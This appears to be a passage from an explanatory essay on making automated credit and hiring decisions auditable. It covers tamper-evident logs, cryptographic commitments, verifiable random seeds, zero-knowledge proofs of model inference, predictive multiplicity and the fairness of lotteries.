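So far the auditor has had to trust the trace. *Accountable Algorithms* points out that a log is an ordinary file, which its owner can rewrite to contain events that never happened. A dishonest lender could refuse an applicant because of her neighbourhood, then run the scorecard on an invented credit file with high utilisation and log that run, and the auditor's replay would match the log.

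Zhou and colleagues describe logs in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing one entry alters every hash after it. This exposes an employee who edits a single entry, but the lender could recalculate the whole chain. The lender can make such recalculation detectable by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry since, and the entry may have been false from the start.

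A log can also mislead when every entry is true. In the lender's lottery for applicants just below the cutoff, each applicant has a one in twenty chance of winning. An employee could rerun the draw until his friend wins, then keep the genuine log of that draw and delete the others. The chance of at least one win in n draws is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 draws and 99% after 90.

### Sealed envelopes and proofs

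*Accountable Algorithms* recommends designing systems so that outsiders don't have to trust the log. Its goal is procedural regularity, which requires the operator to fix the rules before it knows the cases and apply the same rules to every case. Anyone with the rules and inputs must also be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control the random values.

One of its tools is the cryptographic commitment, in which the lender combines a file with a long random key and publishes the hash of the two. The hash does not reveal the file, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file and key with the same hash. If a court later demands the file and the key, it can recalculate the hash and check whether the lender has changed the file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the commitment is 32 bytes long, however large the file.

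The credit card lender could publish a commitment to its scorecard before it accepts applications. When it decides a case, it could publish commitments to the applicant's file and the result. If the lender committed to the wrong file or lost the key, the court would notice but would not learn which rules the lender had used.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If A is the commitment to the rules, B to the inputs and C to the outcome, the lender can prove that the rules in A, applied to the inputs in B, give the outcome in C. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the points table. If other applicants' proofs refer to the same A, the lender used the same rules for them. The lender could also prove that the applicant's score would have been the same with a different entry for sex.

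The proof does not show that B contains her real credit file. A credit bureau could help by digitally signing the file it sends, so that the lender cannot replace it with an invented one.

The article applies these tools to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 green cards a year. The State Department puts the applicants from each country in random order and takes the required number from the top of the list. Its software apparently used random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. In the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year, programming errors initially produced the wrong results. Some applicants suspect the government of favouritism, and this suspicion can expose winners to reprisals. The department cannot simply publish everyone's application, because many people do not want others to know they applied.

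Under the proposed design, the department would publish commitments to its software and the applications, use a seed it could not control, and prove that the software, applications and seed together produced the announced result. The department would still find it hard to prove that no official had added fake applicants and planned to give their places away.

### A seed that nobody controls

The lender could run its own lottery as follows. Small numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

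1. The lender chooses a secret number between 0 and 19, say 13, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Applications close. The lender numbers the people in the band and publishes a commitment to the list.
3. A public draw, for example with lottery balls, produces another number between 0 and 19, say 11.
4. The lender reveals the 13 and its key. The seed is the remainder when 13 + 11 = 24 is divided by 20, which is 4.
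5. An applicant wins if her number plus the seed is divisible by 20.

Applicant 47 loses because 47 + 4 = 51, and applicant 56 wins because 56 + 4 = 60. Whatever secret number the lender chose, each result of the public draw gives a different seed, so a fair draw makes all 20 seeds equally likely.

The lender must number the applicants and choose its secret number before the public draw, or it could use the result to cheat. For example, it could help applicant 47 by choosing 2, which would make the seed 13, and 47 + 13 = 60. An outsider who rigs the public draw cannot choose the winner without knowing the secret number. The lender and the organiser of the draw could still cheat together, so *Accountable Algorithms* suggests combining random values from several sources, including the applicants.

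The lender might refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, but it cannot substitute another number, and a court could treat the refusal as evidence against the lender. A real system would use much longer numbers and calculate each applicant's seed by hashing together the secret value, the public value and the application number.

For a language model, the seed would determine every random choice of words. But if the rounding errors depend on other people's requests, the operator could still rerun a borderline case until it got the answer it wanted. Batch-invariant software prevents this on a given type of hardware.

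### People and other companies

A complete record of the computation can miss the cause of a wrong decision. If a card issuer failed to report the applicant's limit, the lender's software may have worked as designed. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording how data moves between systems and companies, because data often becomes invisible once it crosses those boundaries. With such a record, the lender could trace the 75% utilisation back through the credit bureau to the card issuer, and find out who later relied on the refusal. In the case of CK, the Austrian phone customer, a provenance record could have identified the profile the operator received.

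Cobbe and colleagues base their idea of reviewability on English administrative law, under which courts examine the whole process that led to a decision. The lender's record would cover its reasons for commissioning a scorecard, the choice of training data, the tests, the approval of the rule for missing values, what a loan officer saw and how the lender handled the complaint. A reviewer can judge from this record whether the steps were lawful, even though nobody can replay them.

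The two approaches overlap and share authors. Provenance is more useful for finding where a wrong figure came from, and reviewability for finding who decided to rely on it. Neither requires a company to record everything. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can make a process harder to understand, and that companies may use the excess to hide what matters.

### Exact proofs for large models

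Researchers can now prove the output of models large enough to be useful. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that in 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Solberg's own system, also called Sable, takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. The table compares the three systems.

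| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

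A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A lender could afford either for a credit decision. Other systems are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took 526 seconds on an ordinary processor.

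The proofs differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, FlashProve proves only the first token the model chooses after a 1,024-token text. That could be enough for a lender whose model answers "approve" or "refuse", but not for a refusal letter. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including random choices made from a fixed seed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs that cover full replies and hide the weights.

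Both Sable and FlashProve replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. The lender has to use the whole-number version from the start, because the proof does not cover decisions made by the ordinary one. The two versions' outputs can differ noticeably. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two newer models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. A lender would need to repeat its accuracy and fairness tests on the whole-number version.

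Another kind of proof covers the fairness of a whole model. *FairZK* (2025) took 343 seconds to prove a fairness measure for a model with 47 million weights. It was up to 1,789 times faster than earlier approaches because it calculates fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset. A refused applicant could not learn anything about her own result from the proof.

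### Checks that allow for rounding

Approximate checks take less computation and work with a model's ordinary arithmetic. Solberg describes one called TOPLOC, in which the provider records a compact summary of the model's internal values. A verifier with the same model repeats the calculation and tests whether its values match the summary closely enough. FlashProve has a similar optional check, which accepts tokens that were not the model's first choice if they pass a looser test.

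As with rounding errors, the tolerance matters only near the cutoff. If the check allows an error of 0.5 points and an applicant scores 619.8, approval and denial both fall within the tolerance, and a dishonest lender could choose between them. Such cases need an exact replay or human review.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves time by having the provider commit to all the model's internal values, then reveal only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. Checking the revealed values takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof. This is weaker evidence than a full proof, because an auditor who sees only part of the calculation can miss an error in the rest.

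### Retired models and storage

If a lender rents a model, the provider may have withdrawn it by the time an applicant complains. Nobody outside the provider can then run the model, even if the lender recorded its exact version name. If the weights are public, the lender can avoid this by keeping a copy. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 GB at two bytes per weight, and one copy serves every decision made with it. With a closed model, the lender could try to negotiate continued access for auditors.

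A proof made on the day of the decision remains valid after the model is gone, because the verifier does not need the weights. But it does not show what would have happened with different inputs, such as 30% utilisation. Without a proof, the lender can still show what it sent to the model, what came back and how its software turned the reply into a refusal. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that such a record can make a result traceable even if nobody can repeat the model's run. But the applicant would have to trust that the stored reply is genuine.

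Zhou and colleagues call the storage and engineering costs of full audit trails an open problem. Storing the text is manageable. If an agent makes 24 model calls of 10,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, its trace takes up roughly 1 MB, so a million such decisions would fit on a 1 TB drive. Storing every number the model calculates takes far more space. For a single text of 16,384 tokens, Sable calculates about 600 billion numbers, which take up 2.4 TB at four bytes each. It is far cheaper to calculate them again. Proofs fall in between, at about 141 MB per Sable proof, or 141 TB for a million.

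### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain a decision. Cryptographic commitments weaken that argument, because a lender can publish a commitment to its rules without revealing them, then open it later for a court under a confidentiality order. Zero-knowledge proofs let the public check individual decisions as well. Sable's proofs are unsuitable for secret models, since about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

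Data protection law is harder to reconcile with keeping the trace. The trace contains the applicant's financial history, and the GDPR limits how long a company may keep it and for what purposes. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased. Singh and colleagues point out that the same law gives companies a reason to track data, because they need to know where it came from and who received it to honour erasure requests.

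A lender can reduce the conflict by separating the personal data from the rest of the trace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that structured records make sensitive fields easier to identify, so the lender can restrict access to them and delete them on time. The points table and software versions contain no personal data and can stay in the archive.

When the retention period ends, the lender could offer the applicant a copy of her credit file and its key, then delete both but keep the commitment, which would no longer reveal anything about her. If she complained years later, she could produce her copies, and an auditor could check them against the commitment and replay the decision with the archived scorecard. If she had not kept them, nobody could replay the decision.

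## Does a reproducible decision count as a fair one?

A reproducible decision can still be unfair. Suppose a lender added a line to its scorecard that refuses every woman. An auditor could reproduce each refusal exactly, and the lender could prove that it had fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone. The rule would still be illegal and unfair, and its reproducibility would only make the discrimination easier to prove.

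Fairness is harder to judge when a model uses no forbidden information and always gives an applicant the same answer, but would have given the opposite answer if its developers had trained it with a different random seed. A refused applicant could not discover this by rerunning the decision, because the model would refuse her every time.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the term "model multiplicity" for equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. The table shows how two such models might decide ten loan applications.

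| Applicants | If approved | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Repay | Approves | Approves |
| 5 | Repays | Approves | Refuses |
| 6 | Repays | Refuses | Approves |
| 7 | Defaults | Refuses | Approves |
| 8 | Defaults | Approves | Refuses |
| 9 and 10 | Default | Refuses | Refuses |

Each model makes two mistakes and approves six people, five of whom repay. The lender cannot choose between the models by accuracy or approval rate, yet the choice decides the outcome for four of the ten applicants.

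Two models that answer yes or no can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong about her. If each is wrong about a share e of people, they can disagree about at most a share 2e. The models in the example reach this limit, since each is wrong about 20% of people and they disagree about 40%. If each model is right about 95% of people, they can disagree about at most 10%.

Black and colleagues also prove that disagreement disappears as models approach the best possible accuracy, provided that no case is a coin toss. Suppose every applicant's outcome can be predicted with at least 60% accuracy, and two models each have an error rate one percentage point above the minimum. The models then disagree about at most 10% of people. But lenders don't know the minimum error rate, and some borrowers' outcomes may be close to a coin toss. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites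 a proof that some multiplicity is inevitable when the training data are finite.

Real credit models can be almost impossible to rank by accuracy. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* reports on 100 models of credit card default that differed only in their seeds. Their median accuracy was 79.53%, with a 95% interval from 79.25% to 79.77%.

To measure how much the choice of model matters for one person, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define self-consistency. It is the probability that two models agree about her if they come from the same training process but learned from different samples of the data. If a lender trains B models, of which B₁ approve her and B₀ refuse her, the estimate is

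self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

With 100 models, the measure is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.82 for a 90 to 10 split and about 0.5 for an even split. It doesn't depend on which models are right, so it can be 1 even when all 100 are wrong about an applicant.

### How many people the choice affects

The first measurements came from criminal justice. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun found that equally good models of reoffending could give the same person conflicting predictions. Black and colleagues credit them with the term "predictive multiplicity". One of their measures, ambiguity, is the share of people for whom at least one competing model would change the prediction. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapted this measure to risk scores and found that ambiguity in rearrest predictions was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people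 and 98% for Hispanic people.

Ambiguity counts a person even if only one model in a thousand gives a different prediction, so it can exaggerate how arbitrary a typical decision is. Self-consistency accounts for how many models disagree. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled data about criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least about 18% of the models disagreed with the majority for each of them. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly. On the Adult census data, most people scored above 0.9, but the predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

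Deterministic training would not have removed this variation. Cooper and colleagues also trained 100 logistic regressions on different samples of the COMPAS data. A logistic regression has essentially one best solution for a given set of data, so the seed hardly matters. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant, but their predictions for another were evenly split. The second defendant's prediction depended on which other people were in the sample.

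More recent evidence is less alarming. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built interpretable models from data on prison inmates and found that similarly accurate ones agreed far more often than the worst-case limit requires. Models with different coefficients often gave the same inmate the same prediction. A lender therefore has to measure how much its own models disagree, because it can't infer this from their equal accuracy.

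Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of graph network to detect illicit Bitcoin transactions, using 50 seeds and ten ways of splitting the data. Between 22.8% and 30.0% of labels flipped across seeds. The network that ran deterministically had the highest flip rate, which they attribute to its weaker ability to tell borderline cases apart. These percentages do not carry over to decisions about credit or jobs, which are different tasks, but the result shows that a network can run deterministically and still depend heavily on its training seed.

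### Does an arbitrary decision wrong the applicant?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness in a single decision is not in itself a wrong. A trained model applies a rule consistently, so its decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of having no rule behind them, but the rule may be poor. For example, a lender's model might refuse people who opened their first account in March because a few such people in the training data defaulted. The lender then loses good customers, but Creel and Hellman do not think it generally owes applicants a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently. A lender does wrong applicants if it discriminates by race, or perhaps if it breaks a promise to use certain criteria, but in those cases the wrong is the discrimination or the broken promise rather than the arbitrariness.

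On this view, a model is arbitrary only if it serves the lender's purposes badly. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that choosing one of several equally accurate models would therefore not be arbitrary. They still think relying on a single model can be unfair for other reasons.

One reply is that lenders should treat like cases alike. Applicants 5 and 6 in the example would both repay, but model A approves only one of them. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only in relation to some purpose. If the purpose is to find people who will repay, a model that approves only one of two good borrowers is merely less accurate, and they have already argued that using an imperfect tool wrongs nobody.

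Another reply is that the lender owes the applicant a reason. Black and colleagues ask how a lender can justify a refusal when an equally accurate model would have approved the same person. The lender can't answer that it used the most accurate model if several models tie. Black and colleagues read US credit law as protecting applicants from careless decisions, even when they could try another lender. Creel and Hellman think that a duty to explain has other purposes, such as exposing illegal factors and letting applicants correct false data.

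The law gives the applicant only part of what Black and colleagues want. They acknowledge that lenders must explain each decision but must justify their method only when facing a disparate impact claim. Regulation B no longer supports such claims, so someone refused a credit card now has even less chance of learning why the lender chose its model. In Europe, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They propose measuring individual accuracy by how much the predictions of equally good models differ for each person. No court has ruled on this reading, and the duties do not start until December 2027.

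The applicant's complaint has some force even if Creel and Hellman are right about the lender's duties. If a reason is any factor without which the result would have been different, the training seed is as much a reason for her refusal as her credit utilisation. An adverse action notice could accurately list her utilisation and omit the seed.

Multiplicity also lets a dishonest lender hide discrimination. It could train 100 models, keep the one that refuses the people it dislikes, and defend the choice by its accuracy. The same freedom lets an honest lender look for the model with the smallest gap between groups. An auditor who has the chosen model's training seed learns nothing from it about the 99 models that the lender discarded. Black and colleagues therefore recommend that developers write down in advance what a model must achieve besides accuracy, such as similar error rates across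 groups, and document how they chose among the models that qualified.

### The same rule at every employer

Creel and Hellman see a moral problem when many companies use the same rule. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, a person who applies to all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being rejected every time. If they all use the same model, the chance is 50%. A mistake that would have kept her from one interview now keeps her from ten, and exclusion on that scale needs a justification. Even for a good model, it may not be enough that the model serves the employers' purposes, and an arbitrary model lacks even that justification.

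*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3 million people who sent 4 million applications to positions that all used algorithms from one vendor. Of those who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Some of the excess could reflect real differences in qualifications. Racial disparities were also large, with 25.87% of applications from Black applicants going to positions whose results showed adverse impact against Black applicants by US standards.

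The algorithms were deterministic, so Bommasani and colleagues could calculate what would have happened if everyone had applied to every position. This reproducibility helped them study the exclusion, but it would also let an algorithm repeat the same mistake about a person indefinitely.

Using different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and simulated the possible effects on hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that the models' shared biases exclude some groups from all employers more often than other groups.

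*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much it helps to spread rejections around. If 100 people apply for the same ten jobs, 90 will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or ten. Using different algorithms would bring more applicants to a human recruiter's attention, but that helps little unless it changes who gets a job. This objection is strong for a single round of hiring but weaker if the same people lose in every round, because using different algorithms could then spread the jobs among more people over time.

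### The case for lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness sometimes requires randomness. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, based for example on need or merit. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, although her claim is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives her a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim.

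Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that such a lottery can itself be very unfair. If the chances of survival were 99% and 1%, the person with the weaker claim could still win. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore propose a partial lottery. An employer with 20 interviews to offer could give ten to the top ten candidates and hold a weighted draw for the other ten among the next 20. Candidates with the weakest claims would not enter the draw.

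A partial lottery can be nearly as accurate as choosing the people with the highest predicted risk, because models are bad at ranking people near the cutoff. Jain, Creel and Wilson tested this with data on unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Of the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% did stay unemployed that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Using a partial lottery for half of the places lowered the share among those chosen by only 0.8 percentage points.

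Their second method uses the disagreement between models. They trained 11 models on different samples and gave a place to everyone ranked in the top quarter by all 11. The others entered a draw, weighted by how many models had ranked them in the top quarter. With random forests, the draw decided 32% of the places, and the share of well-chosen people fell by 0.2 percentage points.

In simulations with several decision-makers, lotteries also reduced the number of people whom everyone rejected. When there were more than two decision-makers and places for a quarter of the applicants, a partial lottery cut this number by more than 20% while lowering expected success by about two percentage points. These results assume that each decision-maker holds its own draw.

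The argument fits job interviews better than credit cards. Interviews are scarce, so interviewing one candidate means refusing another. A lender with a credit score cutoff of 620 can issue a card to everyone who reaches it, so refusing one applicant does not free a card for someone else. Jain, Creel and Wilson limit their proposal to scarce goods and reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant on the facts and not by comparison with other defendants.

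A lottery gives two identical candidates the same chance, though it can't give them the same result when only one interview is left. Manipulation is a more serious concern, because an employer could reject someone out of prejudice and blame the draw, unless it uses a seed that outsiders can check. The employer also has to justify using a lottery at all. Black and colleagues distinguish random choices, which are made deliberately, from arbitrary ones, which nobody has thought about. They quote two legal scholars who wrote that "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned".

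Jain, Creel and Wilson reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery in providing this variety, because people's errors are not spread evenly. Social bias often concentrates them on already disadvantaged groups.

### What the remedies do to the explanation

Suppose a lender has trained 100 equally accurate models, and 70 of them refuse an applicant. Her self-consistency is 0.58. The table shows what happens to her under five policies.

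| Policy | Result | What the lender can tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model | Refused by 70 of the 100 possible choices | That model's reasons |
| Follow the majority | Refused | Reasons based on all the models |
| Abstain if self-consistency is below 0.75 | A loan officer decides | The officer's reasons, and the model's if it contributed |
| Follow the most favourable model | Approved | No refusal to explain |
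| Draw a model for each applicant | 70% chance of refusal | The drawn model's reasons and a record of the draw |

A majority vote works well unless the models are almost evenly split. If 60% of the models the lender could train would approve an applicant, a vote of 101 of them approves her about 98% of the time. At 52%, the vote approves her only about 66% of the time, so a new set of models could easily reverse the result. Voting also cannot correct mistakes that all the models share. In a healthcare case study, *Allocation Multiplicity* found that sampled models kept excluding the same people, even though many other selections would have been equally useful. With 25 qualified candidates for ten places, for example, there are more than 3.2 million equally useful selections.

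Combining models can also make the reasons more stable, according to earlier work that Black and colleagues cite. If the models are tree ensembles and the lender averages their scores, the average is a larger tree ensemble, and TreeSHAP can still calculate exact reasons. A vote is harder to explain, because forty models might refuse the applicant mainly for her utilisation and thirty for her short credit history, and the lender would have to decide which reason to put first. If every lender used the same vote, there would again be one rule for everyone. Black and colleagues suggest that in lending and hiring, each company could instead pick its own model at random from those that meet its criteria.

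Abstaining removes many of the model's least reliable predictions. On the Adult data, a typical single random forest misclassified about 17% of people. Cooper and colleagues abstained whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75, which in practice requires about 85% of the models to agree. The error rate was 8% for the remaining people and close to 40% for those set aside. On COMPAS, however, this rule would set aside almost half of the cases. Averaging groups of models before applying the rule reduced abstentions on Adult, but the error rate for the remaining people rose to 14%. Abstention can also affect some groups more than others, as it did men in the Adult data.

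The applicant then gets a decision from an officer who can look into her file and ask her questions, but nobody can replay the officer's judgment. The officer may also rely on a score that would have been different with another seed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity generally examines only the model's output and doesn't test whether such differences affect people's decisions. A lender could show the officer how much the models disagree, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend, so that he doesn't mistake one model's score for a firm prediction.

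Singh and Castillo found that giving each inmate the lowest risk score from any of the models was an effective remedy. For a lender, the equivalent is to approve anyone whom at least one model approves. In the example with ten applicants, this policy approves eight people, two of whom default, whereas each model alone approves six, one of whom defaults. The lender would have to accept the extra loss or raise its standards. But it could explain its decision to the two people it still refuses better than under the other policies, because neither model would have approved them.

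The lender could also try to make the models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes correcting them with data not used in training, which reduces disagreement but sacrifices some accuracy. The seed then affects the decisions of fewer applicants, and the reasons on a notice depend less on which model the lender happened to deploy.

If the lender draws a model at random for each applicant, an honest refusal letter must give the drawn model's reasons and also tell the applicant that she had a 30% chance of approval. The reasons explain why that model refused her, but 30 other equally accurate models would have approved her. Using a single model with a fixed seed would make the letter simpler, but the letter would then omit that those 30 models would have given her the card.
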